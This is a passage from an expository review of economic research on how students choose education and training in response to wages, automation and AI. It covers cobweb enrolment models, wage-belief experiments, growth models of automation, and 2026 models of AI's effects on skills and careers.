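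This evidence shows that engineering enrolment moves in waves and that pay and job prospects have much to do with it, but it doesn't show that students were short-sighted. Research spending rose quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and was lower by the early 1970s, so students with perfect foresight would also have enrolled in waves. Even sensible students would use current salaries to predict future ones. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because an equation with several explanatory variables can easily fit twenty yearly observations.

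Freeman (1975), in *Legal Cobwebs*, made a similar argument about lawyers. Pashigian (1976), in *The Market for Lawyers*, objected that large, repeated forecasting errors would give people an obvious way to profit by training when others did not. Legal training is also general enough that law graduates can go into business when lawyers' pay is low. Pashigian's model carries the stock of lawyers over from year to year and assumes that students have rational expectations, meaning they use the available information and are right on average.

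According to Syverson, Pashigian found that the number of lawyers adjusted very slowly and concluded that the cobweb pattern did not describe the profession. However, the model assumes rational expectations, so its results can't prove that students have them. Pashigian also notes that the American Bar Association regulated entry by new law schools and that universities had little incentive to expand existing ones. The lack of cycles may therefore reflect a shortage of law school places as much as good forecasting.

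Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, returned to engineers and found enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. They agreed with Freeman that students respond strongly, but disagreed about what students respond to. In their model, students compare expected earnings over a whole career, and new graduates join the engineers already at work. The model implies that crowded engineering schools deter new students, who expect to graduate into a crowded profession, whereas students in a cobweb model ignore the classes ahead of them.

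The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of Ryoo and Rosen's work, which tried four assumptions about what students base their expectations on: estimated future wages, past wages, both, or current wages alone. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead, which makes supply less volatile than in a cobweb model. They therefore argued that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless governments know more about the future than students do.

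Comparing the assumptions on the same data is a fairer test than fitting a cobweb model alone. But current and future salaries tend to move together, so a single national series can only roughly separate them, and a model of the average student can fit well even if many students are short-sighted. Researchers who discussed the early version noted that changes of direction are much harder to forecast than trends and show up in the data only years later, and that the model leaves out immigration. The National Academy of Engineering thinks that temporary visas for skilled workers have made the cycles shorter and smaller since 1990, because foreign engineers can arrive within about a year.

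### What do students believe about wages?

Enrolment data can't show what wages students expect, so other researchers asked them. The researchers then gave some students correct wage figures and checked whether their choices changed.

Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, surveyed 2,250 boys in their last year of compulsory schooling in the Dominican Republic. Men who had finished secondary school earned 41 percent more than men who had only finished primary school. The boys' estimates implied a gain of 9 percent, and 42 percent of the boys expected no gain. At half of the 150 schools, chosen at random, interviewers told the boys the actual earnings at the end of the survey.

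Over the next four years, the boys at those schools completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average than the others. The least poor boys gained 0.33 years. The poorest boys raised their estimates just as much but gained no schooling, probably because their families could not afford it.

Because the schools that got the information were chosen at random, the experiment shows that beliefs about pay affect schooling. It is weaker evidence about graduates in rich countries. Jensen cites several studies in which American high-school seniors and college students had a fairly accurate idea of the return to college. The boys were also wrong about existing wages, which is a different problem from predicting future wages.

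American students know less about pay in individual subjects. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, surveyed 488 undergraduates at New York University in 2010. On average, the students' estimates of what 30-year-old women with economics or business degrees earned were 31 percent too high. The median student underestimated the pay of women with engineering or computing degrees by 10 percent. Many students erred in the opposite direction to the average, and these errors partly cancel out in total enrolment, whereas a cobweb requires errors that most students share.

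The researchers then showed the students the true figures and asked again what they expected to earn and how likely they were to graduate in each field. Before the students saw the figures, those who expected 1 percent more pay in a field, relative to the humanities, had about 1.6 percent higher odds of choosing it. Some of that link may reflect taste, since students who like a subject may also expect to do well in it. Comparing each student's answers before and after removes fixed tastes and reduces the effect to 0.15 percent, or 0.275 percent when the most extreme changes of mind are excluded. The effect was nearly twice as large for first- and second-year students, who can switch fields more easily. In a fuller model of lifetime earnings, the response was only 0.03 to 0.07 percent, and taste was the main influence on choice.

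If η for a field were 0.15 or even 0.3, wage swings would vanish almost immediately and enrolment would barely react to automation, which conflicts with the strong response that Ryoo and Rosen found. The experiment probably understates the response of a whole generation, because its students were already enrolled at a selective university and gave only their intentions, a few minutes after seeing the figures. The national data may overstate the effect of wages, because a hiring boom changes more than expected pay. Syverson reads Freeman's results as a response to job openings more than to salaries. The true response to pay alone therefore probably lies between the experimental and national estimates.

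### When AI teaches the skills it replaces

Schools and universities, like students, can misjudge the future. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a planner who divides students' time between two skills. AI makes one skill, such as routine programming, easier to teach, but it also does that work more cheaply than people can. AI helps less in teaching the other skill, such as negotiation, which keeps its value at work.

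A naive planner chooses the time for programming, tA, out of a total T to maximise

pA·fA(tA, AI) + pB·fB(T − tA, AI)

Here fA and fB give the skill students gain, and pA and pB are the wages for each skill before AI spread. An informed planner solves the same problem using the wages after AI has spread. Peterson defines the mismatch as the difference between the students' and the planner's choices of tA, as a share of T.

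For example, suppose that students split their time evenly between programming and another skill, that both skills pay the same wage at first, and that each skill grows with the square root of the time spent on it. AI then makes time spent on programming 20 percent more productive. The naive planner raises programming's share of the timetable from 50 to 59 percent. If the wage for programming has meanwhile fallen by 30 percent, the best share is 41 percent. The mistake lowers students' earnings by about 1.6 percent. The loss is small because pay for the extra programming skill makes up for more than four-fifths of the pay students lose by learning less of the other skill.

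Peterson proves that the mismatch grows steadily as AI spreads, but the proof assumes that the wage loss outweighs the teaching gain. If the programming wage in the example fell by only 10 percent, even the informed planner would raise programming's share to 54 percent. The naive planner would still teach too much of it, but the mismatch would not necessarily grow steadily.

Students in a cobweb model fail to foresee how many others will make the same choice. Peterson's naive planner makes a different mistake, overlooking that the technology that improves teaching will also lower the value of what is taught.

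The model only works if the skills AI teaches well are also the ones AI replaces. Peterson tested this with a pilot survey of 20 educators, a convenience sample. Each educator rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills, which gave ratings for 90 of the 194 skills on the list. A language model then ranked the skills by how easily AI could replace them at work in the next five to ten years. The rank correlation between the educators' ratings and the language model's ranking was 0.377. This means that in about 69 percent of pairs, ignoring ties, the skill that ranked higher on one measure also ranked higher on the other.

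The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it compares one set of opinions with another. The survey didn't measure how much students learned or what happened to wages, and most skills had only one or two ratings. Peterson calls the evidence suggestive and uses it only to motivate the model.

In the model, wages also depend only on how far AI has spread, not on how many people have each skill. In reality, if schools taught less programming, programmers would become scarcer and their pay would partly recover, so an informed planner would cut back less. Teaching more programming would lower the wage further and make the naive planner's mistake more harmful. The naive planner also never updates the old wages. A school that checked wages every few years would correct its mistake after a delay, much as students do in a cobweb model.

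### Does AI make wages harder to forecast?

AI probably makes it harder to forecast whether the graduate wage premium will rise or fall. The American premium rose for about twenty years from 1979, so a student in 1985 who expected the recent trend to continue would have been right. Students today can't rely on a trend in the same way, because models differ on whether AI will raise or lower the premium. AI tools can also improve several times during one degree.

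The right choice may also depend on how far a student takes a subject. In an extension of Peterson's model, basic programming keeps some value because people need it to direct and check AI, and experts still earn a premium. AI most directly replaces the skills in between, so the best plan is to learn either the basics or enough to become an expert. Students can't see this from average pay for programmers.

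Predicting wages was already hard before AI. Students who entered engineering in the mid-1960s could hardly have foreseen the downturn of the early 1970s. No study compares how accurately students predicted wages under different technologies, so it is unclear how much harder predicting them has become.

Uncertainty about future wages can change students' choices even if their forecasts are right on average. Wiswall and Zafar estimated that the students they studied strongly disliked risk, and in Palazzo's model of AI, risk aversion affects which training people choose. A field with the same expected pay but a less certain future will attract fewer students.

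Shared mistakes would move the overall premium only slowly. If every student underestimated the premium by 10 log points for ten years, relative supply would end up about 2.2 log points lower with η at 1, and the premium about 1.4 log points higher with σ at 1.6. The students who did not enrol because of the mistake would bear much more of the cost. In a single field, the effect on new graduates could be larger. If the students now turning away from computing are overreacting to a weak market for beginners, those who enrol anyway will graduate in a small class and earn more than today's wages suggest.

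## What do growth models predict when machines replace low-skill workers and schooling is a choice?

The calculations so far have treated automation as an outside shock to which students adjust. In growth models, the pace of automation also depends on how many people study, because graduates do most of the research behind new machines. Automation in turn changes the reward for studying. Economists built most of these models with factory robots in mind, but the same equations can show what would happen if machines replaced graduates.

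### Graduates who invent the machines

Prettner and Strulik (2017), in *The Lost Race Against the Machine*, model people who live for three periods of about 25 years each. They go to school in the first, work and save in the second, and live on their savings in the third. Output is

Y = H^(1−α) · (L^α + x1^α + x2^α + … + xA^α)

H is the number of graduates in production, L is the number of non-graduates, and each x is the quantity of one type of machine. A is the number of types, which grows through research that only graduates can do. The exponent α, set at 0.55 in the main simulation, measures how much output depends on work that machines can also do. If each worker earns what an extra worker adds to output, wages are

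wL = α·(H/L)^(1−α)

wH = (1−α)·Y/H

A new type of machine raises the graduate wage premium because it raises output, and therefore graduates' wages, while leaving non-graduates' wages unchanged. For non-graduates, the extra demand from higher output exactly offsets the work lost to the machine. Their wages rise only if the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rises.

In this model, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates, σ, is 1 when there are no machines. It rises towards 1/(1−α), or about 2.2, as machines take over low-skill work.

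### Who enrols?

Each person has a learning ability, a, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Getting a degree takes a share of a young person's time equal to

e = ψ/a − θ

The parameters ψ and θ set how hard college is, and the effort grows without limit as ability approaches zero. Giving up the time costs −B·log(1−e) in well-being, where B is the weight on leisure. The degree raises consumption in work and retirement, which is worth (1+β)·log(wH/wL) once the person starts work. A young person multiplies that by β, the weight on the next period of life, and enrols if

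−B·log(1−e) < β(1+β)·log(wH/wL)

Let w be the non-graduate wage divided by the graduate wage, and let k = β(1+β)/B. Dividing by −B and removing the logarithms gives 1 − e > w^k. Replacing e with ψ/a − θ and solving for a gives the ability above which people enrol:

a > ψ/(1 + θ − w^k)

As the premium grows without limit, w^k shrinks to zero and the threshold falls to ψ/(1+θ). With ψ at 0.8 and θ at 0.55, about 52 percent of people never graduate, however high the premium.

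The working paper prints exp(k)·w where the enrolment condition implies w^k. Both versions give the same 52 percent, but they differ at ordinary premiums. With the paper's other parameters, for 30 percent of people to graduate, graduates must earn 3.2 times as much as others under the printed formula and 36 times as much under the corrected one. The simulations probably use the printed formula, since a ratio of 36 would imply far more inequality than they ever reach. With a smaller B, the corrected formula would give premiums similar to the printed one's, so the error affects the details of the simulated path more than its direction.

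The limit on how many people can graduate is an assumption about ability and effort. Prettner and Strulik chose ψ and θ so that about 30 percent of people would have degrees at the end of the twentieth century, not to match a measured maximum. With a second set of parameters in the same paper, 56 percent of people never graduate. *Fiscal policy and human capital in the race against the machine* (Angelini, Niemann and Röser, 2024) uses a different assumption, taken from the published version of the model, that ability follows a bell curve like IQ scores and half of the population can't graduate.

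### What the simulations show

The main simulation starts in 1900. Research produces new machines, which raise the graduate wage premium, so more people go to college. Some of the additional graduates become researchers, so machines arrive faster and the premium rises further. The larger supply of graduates limits this rise at first. Once everyone able to graduate does so, supply can't grow any more, and the premium keeps rising for as long as research continues.

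Non-graduates' wages end up about 1.4 times their starting level, entirely because there are fewer non-graduates. Their combined wages fall by 7 percent. When Prettner and Strulik make researchers in their model more productive, the economy grows faster, more people graduate and incomes become more unequal.

A second simulation uses parameters chosen to match the slowdown in American productivity growth since the middle of the twentieth century. Inequality still keeps rising, because the premium grows as long as researchers invent any new machines, even at a slowing pace. This result challenges the argument, made by some commentators, that robots could not be replacing many workers while productivity growth was falling.

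The second simulation matches the rise in income inequality well, but its share of graduates rises more slowly than the real share did. Prettner and Strulik suggest that their simple formula for well-being may limit how fast enrolment can respond, or that people went to college for reasons other than the premium. The second explanation fits US history, since new public universities and the Vietnam draft also raised enrolment.

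### Can taxes on robots help non-graduates?

A tax that moves money from graduates to non-graduates makes a degree less attractive. If fewer people enrol, more non-graduates compete for the same work and there are fewer researchers. If the graduate share of the workforce drops from 40 to 38 percent and α is 0.55, the formula for wL implies that non-graduates' wages fall by 3.7 percent. A transfer worth 3 percent of their pay would then leave them worse off.

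Prettner and Strulik (2019), in *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality*, found that it is hard to raise the incomes of low-skilled people when technology and education both respond, whether a progressive wage tax or a robot tax funds the transfers. Redistribution clearly helped the poor only when the graduate share had stopped changing. Education subsidies could even reduce education, depending on who paid for them. In the journal version, Prettner and Strulik (2020) conclude more generally that standard policy proposals can have unintended effects on inequality, growth and welfare under either tax.

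Those results depend on how the government uses the tax revenue. In the model by Angelini and colleagues, taxes also pay for schools and universities, which make workers more productive. When the model is fitted to US data, a higher tax on wages raises both growth and inequality, because university graduates gain most from the extra spending. A higher robot tax lowers both, because it directly reduces only the wages of graduates, who work with the machines. Raising the two taxes together can increase growth and reduce inequality.

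The best policy in their model cuts the robot tax at first, to encourage invention, and raises it later as the premium grows. This result assumes the government pays for universities. If students pay most of the cost, as in the United States, the best robot tax is zero. Models in this family therefore don't support a general case for or against taxing robots.

### Running the model backwards

The enrolment threshold also shows how students would respond if machines replaced graduates and the premium fell. The table uses the corrected formula with ψ = 0.8, θ = 0.55 and k = 2.88. This value of k means that 40 percent of people graduate when the wage ratio is 1.70, as in the earlier examples.

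| Graduate wage ÷ non-graduate wage | Share who graduate | Supply response (η) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 46.9% | 0.2 |
| 2.00 | 43.4% | 0.6 |
| 1.70 | 40.0% | 1.2 |
| 1.53 | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| 1.30 | 26.0% | 4.8 |
| 1.10 | 0% | – |

As in Athreya and Eberly's dropout model, enrolment responds more to a fall in the premium than to a rise, here because a rise brings enrolment closer to its limit. A 10 percent fall in the ratio from 1.70 lowers enrolment by 3.7 percent of each generation, while a 10 percent rise adds 2.3 percent. The share of a fall in the premium that lasts is σ/(σ+η), so enrolment would offset later falls in demand more strongly than early ones.

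Suppose next that machines do the same work as graduates, so H and L change places in the production function:

Y = L^(1−α) · (H^α + x1^α + x2^α + … + xA^α)

New machines now raise non-graduates' wages without changing graduates' wages, so the premium falls as machines spread. Fewer people then enrol, which makes graduates scarcer and raises their wages. The premium can't stay below about 10 percent for long, because at that level even the most able students would stop enrolling. If machines kept improving, the premium would approach that floor while the number of graduates shrank, and both groups' wages would then grow at nearly the same rate.

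In the original model, where machines replace low-skill workers, the wage gap between graduates and non-graduates widens forever because people with low ability can't get degrees. If machines replace high-skill workers instead, the gap stops narrowing because anyone can choose not to go to university. Low-skill automation therefore traps some people in the lower-paid group, while high-skill automation mainly hurts those who already have degrees when it arrives.

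The floor's exact value isn't reliable, because the model treats effort as the only burden of college. Adding tuition and lost wages would raise the floor. The floor also exists only if graduates become more valuable as they become scarcer. If AI could do every graduate task at a fixed cost, employers would never pay graduates more than that cost, and enrolment could collapse without restoring their wages.

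The supply of researchers also limits automation. As graduates lost work in production, some would move into research, and automation might speed up for a while. Later, as fewer people graduated, there would be fewer researchers, and the invention of new machines would slow. This limit disappears if AI also does the research.

### When high wages cause automation

In Prettner and Strulik's model, every new machine competes with low-skill labour. In Hémous and Olsen's *The Rise of the Machines* (2022), inventors choose between creating new products and automating existing ones. People make each new product by hand at first, which raises demand for both low-skill and high-skill workers. Automation then lets machines replace some of the low-skill workers who make it.

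Automating pays better when low-skill workers are expensive. The profit of a firm that hasn't automated, as a share of the profit of one that has, is

(1 + φ·wL^(ε−1))^(−μ)

Here φ is the productivity of machines, ε is how easily machines replace low-skill workers in an automated firm, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how strongly costs affect sales. Suppose φ is 1, ε is 3 and μ is 0.5. A firm that hasn't automated then earns 99.5 percent as much as one that has if the low-skill wage is a tenth of the price of a machine, 71 percent if the wage equals the price, and 32 percent if the wage is three times the price.

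An economy therefore passes through three phases. While low-skill wages are low, inventors mostly create new products, and both groups' wages grow at about the same rate. As low-skill wages rise, automation accelerates and the premium grows, and low-skill wages may fall for a time. Finally, the share of automated products stabilizes because inventors keep creating products that machines can't yet make. Low-skill wages then grow again, but more slowly than graduates' wages.

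Fitted to American data for 1963–2012, the model reproduces the main trends in the premium, productivity and workers' share of income. Growth in the premium slows in the 1990s and 2000s even though inventors devote more of their effort to automation. New products constantly lower the share of products that are automated, so when that share is already high, inventors must automate more just to keep it from falling. This is another possible reason for the plateau in the premium, and unlike most of the others it doesn't require technology to have stopped favouring graduates.

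That simulation takes the number of graduates from the data. In an appendix, Hémous and Olsen let workers choose between low-skill and high-skill work. In the long run, the growth rate of low-skill wages as a share of the growth rate of high-skill wages is

(1 + q)/(1 + q + m)

where q measures how strongly workers' choices respond to the premium, and m is larger when automated products take customers from other products more easily. With m at 1, low-skill wages grow half as fast as high-skill wages if nobody can switch (q = 0), and two-thirds as fast if q is 1. Switching helps the people who stay behind as well, because it makes them scarcer. The share of low-skill workers tends to zero in this version, since everyone has at least a little high-skill ability. Prettner and Strulik's version leaves half the population behind because they assume some people can't graduate at all.

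Workers' choices played a larger role in an earlier version of the paper. Hémous and Olsen (2014) reported that, once workers could respond, the model accounted for the American premium, the number of graduates and labour's share of income since the 1960s. This is a better fit for education than Prettner and Strulik obtained, but it is a weak test because the parameters were chosen to match the history of that one country.

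Schooling also affects automation in this kind of model. When more people get degrees, low-skill workers become scarcer and more expensive, so replacing them becomes more profitable. Hémous and Olsen cite a study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues that compared firms selling in different countries. It found that higher low-skill wages in a firm's markets led the firm to patent more automation technology, but not more of other kinds of machinery.

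If high graduate wages encourage the automation of graduate work in the same way, a falling premium would weaken the incentive to automate further. A drop in enrolment would then make graduates more expensive and strengthen that incentive again, so the premium would recover less than it does when the technology is fixed.

Hémous and Olsen also studied a tax on machines, holding the numbers of each kind of worker fixed. The tax immediately lowers the premium, and a small tax raises low-skill wages. It doesn't change the economy's long-run growth rate or the share of products that firms automate. This result is better for non-graduates than Prettner and Strulik's, but it leaves out the students whom a lower premium would discourage from getting a degree.

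### Do more graduates attract technology that suits them?

Inventors can also choose which workers to make more productive. In Daron Acemoglu's 1998 theory of directed technical change, a tool for graduates is more profitable when more graduates can use it. A larger supply of graduates can therefore lead to inventions that raise their relative pay.

The canonical model shows when this happens. The reward for making graduates 1 percent more productive is proportional to their total wages, wH·H. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to the productivity of either graduates (AH) or non-graduates (AL). A 1 percent improvement then takes more inventions where productivity is already high, and inventors divide their effort so that

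(wH·H)/(wL·L) = c·(AH/AL)

where c is a constant that reflects how costly each kind of invention is. Combining this with the wage equation gives two results, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

AH/AL ∝ (H/L)^(σ−1)

wH/wL ∝ (H/L)^(σ−2)

If σ is above 1, a rise in the relative supply of graduates leads to technology that makes them relatively more productive. If σ is above 2, this effect is strong enough that the premium ends up higher than before the supply grew. A somewhat lower σ is enough if past inventions for graduates make later ones easier. The table shows how many log points the premium changes by when the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points.

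| σ with technology fixed | Change in premium at first | Change after inventors respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −6.3 | −4.0 |
| 1.75 | −5.7 | −2.5 |
| 2 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.5 | −4.0 | +5.0 |

The σ in this formula holds technology fixed, so the long-run estimate of 4 from Bils and colleagues, which includes changes in technology, is the wrong value to use here. In the second row, a σ of 1.75 becomes a long-run elasticity of exactly 4 once inventors respond. Directed technical change could therefore explain why long-run estimates are so much higher than traditional ones.

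A σ of about 2 would also fit the long American record. Between 1914 and 2017, the relative supply of graduates grew by about 268 log points, while the premium rose by only 5. But this assumes that the growing number of graduates caused all of the growth in demand for them, which is unlikely. Computers, for instance, may have favoured graduates for reasons unrelated to their number.

### Evidence from Norway's new colleges

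Testing the theory requires an increase in the supply of skilled workers that demand did not cause. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2023), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, used the opening of new colleges in several Norwegian municipalities in the 1970s. If technology had stayed the same, the additional graduates should have lowered skilled wages there. Instead, skilled wages rose, skilled workers became more productive, and investment in research and development grew. Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes interpret this as a sign that plentiful skilled workers may encourage firms to adopt technology that suits those workers, so that long-run demand for skill slopes upward.

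The results are better evidence for the direction of the effects in Acemoglu's theory than for their size. A new college also brings researchers, students and public money to a town, and these can raise local wages even if firms don't change their technology. Firms that want graduates can move to the town from elsewhere in the country, which would raise demand for graduates in the town and lower it in other places. A national rise in the number of graduates would probably do less for their wages than a local one.

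### What if the number of graduates falls?

If fewer people study, the same theory works against graduates. In the earlier example with σ at 1.6 and η at 1, high-skill automation lowers the premium by 10 log points at first, and falling enrolment shrinks the drop to 6.2 in the long run. If inventors respond too, the long-run change in the premium is

p = σ·d/(1 + (2 − σ)·η)

where d is the initial change. This gives a drop of 16/1.4, or 11.4 log points, so the premium ends up lower than it was straight after the automation. Graduates now earn a smaller share of all wages, which makes tools for them less profitable, and this would deepen the fall to 16 log points even if nobody changed their mind about university. Falling enrolment makes graduates scarcer, but it also shrinks the market for those tools, so it recovers only 4.6 of the 16 points.

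This calculation covers only tools that make graduates more productive. Inventors who aim to replace graduates have the opposite incentive, because replacing them saves less money once their wages have fallen. The market for inventions is also largely international. If enrolment fell in one country while graduate numbers kept growing elsewhere, inventors would have little reason to change what they develop. That country's premium would then rise almost as much as it does when technology is fixed.

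## What do models of AI predict when people can choose their training?

The growth models include only one education choice, whether to take a degree. AI affects some graduate jobs much more than others, so students also have to choose a subject or a trade, and then find a first job that will teach them skills. Several models from 2026 include some of these choices. Their predictions range from small changes in relative pay between fields to an economy in which beginners hardly learn at all.

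### Students who avoid uncertain careers

Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models young people who choose among 14 training paths, including college subjects such as law and engineering, technical manual work such as plumbing, and no training. They train when young, work when older and can't switch paths in between. When they choose, they know the average of AI's possible effects on demand for each path and how widely those effects vary, but not which effect will occur.

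Let m be AI's average effect on the log wage for a path if the number of workers stays the same, and x the change in the log of that number. All changes are relative to a path that AI doesn't affect. The change in the expected log wage, p, is then

p = m − 0.35·x

because each extra worker adds a little less to output than the one before. Students dislike risk, so they treat an uncertain wage as if it were a certain wage that is lower by r. This risk penalty is the variance of AI's effect, multiplied by half of a number for how much people dislike risk, which Palazzo sets at 2. The number of people who choose the path changes by

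x = 0.8·(p − r)

where 0.8 is the weight students place on future pay. Solving the two equations gives

x = 0.625·(m − r)

p = 0.78·m + 0.22·r

If students expect AI to raise pay in a field by 10 log points and see no risk in it, the number of people in the field rises by 6.25 log points. The newcomers reduce the wage gain to 7.8 log points, which Palazzo calls the crowding effect.

Suppose AI leaves average demand for the field unchanged but adds a risk penalty of 10 log points. Employment falls by 6.25 log points, and the scarcity raises the expected wage by 2.2 log points, although AI has made no worker more productive. The extra pay covers only about a fifth of the penalty, so the people who stay are mostly those who like the field. If AI made every path equally risky, nobody would switch paths and expected wages wouldn't change.

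In the earlier notation, σ between any two paths is 1/0.35, or 2.9, and η is 0.8. The share of a demand change that lasts is σ/(σ + η), or 78 percent, the same figure as in the equation for p.

Palazzo fitted the model to American wages and employment in 2022 and then added estimates of AI's effects. Employment in architecture, the most uncertain path, falls by 4 percent even though expected demand for it rises, and by 7 percent if students are more averse to risk. On every path, the expected wage stays within 6 percent of its 2022 level. Palazzo doesn't report the college premium, but the 6 percent limit means that the pay ratio between any college subject and any path without college changes by at most 13 percent.

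In Palazzo's model, wages change little mainly because the estimated shifts in demand are small. Palazzo attributes the small wage changes partly to workers moving between paths, but this crowding offsets at most 22 percent of a change in demand.

### How reliable are the numbers behind the model?

Palazzo estimated the shift in demand by comparing the ten-year employment projections that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made in 2021 with those it made in 2024, and treated the difference as the effect of AI. The difference also includes everything else that changed in those three years, such as the recovery from the pandemic.

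Projected employment also differs from projected demand. If employment on a path grows by 10 percent after students have responded, m must have been about 16 percent. If the projections instead assume constant wages, an m of only 3.5 percent is enough for the same growth. The demand shifts in the model could therefore be much too small or much too large.

Palazzo measured uncertainty by the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do and the share it already does. Suppose AI could do 90 percent of the tasks in two occupations, but does 70 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. Under the formula, the occupation with the larger gap is about 12 times as uncertain. But a large gap may only reflect licensing rules or slow adoption. And where the gap is small because AI already does most of an occupation's tasks, AI could still raise or lower workers' pay.

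The gap ranks the paths by risk but doesn't measure how much pay students would give up to avoid that risk. Palazzo scaled the gap to make the average penalty 10 percent, and also tried 5 and 15 percent. The 7 percent fall in architecture comes from the 15 percent case.

Even a 10 percent penalty implies a standard deviation of about 32 log points, so students would have to think it quite normal for AI to raise pay on a path by 37 percent or cut it by 27 percent. The prediction that expected wages stay within 6 percent of their old level is an average over outcomes as far apart as these.

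The model also assumes how strongly students respond. It fixes how much people's tastes for different paths vary, which sets η at 0.8. Wiswall and Zafar's experiment suggests a much weaker response, though their simple comparison between students suggests a stronger one. With η at 0.2, close to the experimental estimates, architecture would lose about 1.2 percent of its workers instead of 4, and 93 percent of any change in demand would last.

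The direction of the results is safer than their size, because it requires only that students dislike risk and that extra workers lower wages.

### AI that makes skilled work easier

In Palazzo's model, students acquire whatever skills their field needs. But AI may also change which skills a job needs, and so who can do it. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models these changes in skill requirements together with learning at work. Each worker has five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), rated from 1 to 7, and each task requires a certain level of each. Althoff and Reichardt estimate the model from a survey that has followed young Americans since 1979, and find that a worker who is one level short in one skill is 4.3 percent less productive at the task.

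AI can augment a task, making every worker faster at it, automate it, or simplify it, lowering the skill it requires, which helps less-skilled workers most. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models to rate about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate case, AI saves 25 percent of workers' time on average and automates 22 percent of tasks. It most often lowers a task's skill requirement by one level. The requirements for writing, judgement and critical thinking are among those that fall most, while those for repairing equipment barely fall.

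If AI progress is moderate, average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent if progress is slow and 33 percent if it is rapid. Low-paid workers gain most, and wages at the very top hardly change. The predicted fall in inequality depends on AI simplifying skilled work so that less-skilled people can do it. Without this simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

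Experiments have repeatedly found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Most compared people who already did the same kind of work, so they don't show that outsiders could do it. Job advertisements provide broader evidence. Since 2022, their use of specialised vocabulary has declined more in occupations where the ratings predict more simplification, and no such difference was emerging before then. Some of the decline could come from employers using AI to write the advertisements, but to explain the difference, that would have to be more common in those occupations.

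Less-educated workers have been slower to adopt AI, which could keep them from benefiting. When Althoff and Reichardt added the cost of adopting AI to their model, using estimates from 2024 surveys, the wage ratio fell by 15 percent instead of 24, and average wages rose by only 0.3 percent. Adoption costs are probably lower now, because tools become easier to use as people and firms gain experience with them.

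### Why average skill falls

Workers in this model learn from tasks somewhat beyond their ability, so easier tasks teach them less. Suppose someone with a verbal skill of 3.5 writes reports that require 5. With the estimated parameters, this person is about 9 percent less productive than a fully qualified writer. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the shortfall shrinks to 1 percent, but the writer learns roughly 45 percent less per hour.

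In the moderate case, average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34 and technical skill from 3.40 to 3.23, while mathematical and manual skill change little. Because of this loss, simplification on its own lowers average wages by about 3 percent, even though it makes people more productive at any given level of skill.

AI also reduces the value of skill. Someone who starts work with one more level of verbal skill gains less from AI than an otherwise identical person, by 0.8 percent of wages. This gap is smallest for manual and mathematical skill.

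Althoff and Reichardt matched these changes to the skills that go with each college major. Engineering, mechanics, architecture and physics gain value relative to other majors, with the largest gains above 1.5 percentage points. Law, political science, philosophy and sociology lose value. Differences this small would hardly change which majors students choose. With η at 0.8, as in Palazzo's model, a 1.5 percent gain would raise enrolment in a field by about 1.2 percent.

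The two models predict opposite outcomes for architects. In Palazzo's model, students avoid architecture because its future is uncertain, which makes architects scarce and raises their expected pay. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, architecture and engineering occupations attract many more workers, because simplification lets in people who couldn't have done the work before. The average wage in these occupations falls relative to other occupations. The architecture major still gains value, because Althoff and Reichardt calculate that value from the major's technical and manual skills, not from what architects earn.

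### When a junior job is the training

Graduates usually need work experience to become experts. Junior lawyers, for example, learn much of their profession by reviewing contracts and researching precedents, which AI can increasingly do. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people gain skill only through such work. Everyone starts as a worker and later becomes a manager. Workers' skill grows faster when they do more of the economy's tasks themselves, and it stops growing once they become managers. Managers create new tasks using the same technology that automates old ones.

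Cheaper AI takes over junior work but also helps managers create more of it. Firms ignore the effect on workers' learning because workers can take their skills elsewhere and no single worker can change a firm's plans by accepting lower pay.

The pay gap between managers and workers depends on how fast workers learn. In a simplified version of the model, people leave the workforce at a rate χ per year and don't otherwise discount the future. Let g be the yearly growth rate of a worker's skill, and let we and wm be the pay per unit of skill for workers and managers. Someone on the point of promotion compares a manager's constant income with a worker's growing one, so

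wm/χ = we/(χ − g)

and therefore

wm/we = 1/(1 − g/χ)

If skill grows at half the rate at which people leave the workforce, managers must earn twice as much per unit of skill as people who keep learning, or nobody would stop learning and become a manager. If it grows at a tenth of that rate, managers need to earn only 11 percent more.

The same technology can then lead to two outcomes. If workers learn quickly, they delay becoming managers, so worker skill is plentiful and cheap. Firms therefore automate less, which leaves juniors plenty of work to learn from. If workers learn slowly, they become managers almost at once, with little skill. Workers are then scarce and expensive, so firms automate more and juniors have even less to learn from.

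Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the fast-learning economy and slows it in the slow-learning one. Afrouzi and colleagues use the term "human-capital trap" for the extreme case, in which AI does all the entry-level work and learning stops.

In the researchers' numerical example, firms' profits are nearly the same in both outcomes, while new workers are much better off over their lives where learning is fast. Firms therefore have little reason to steer the economy away from the slow-learning trap. The example shows that a trap is possible but not how likely it is, because the researchers chose the parameters for illustration. The rate at which people leave the workforce, for instance, implies an average career of 100 years. Some versions of the model with little scope for learning also have only one outcome.

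### Which expert does a beginner learn from?

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) argues that automation could hurt beginners even if no entry-level jobs disappear. In its model, a novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. Each expert needs several novices for routine work. When machines take over some of that work, the best experts hire fewer novices, and the others go to weaker experts who previously couldn't afford any. All the novices still have jobs, but fewer of them are trained by the best experts.

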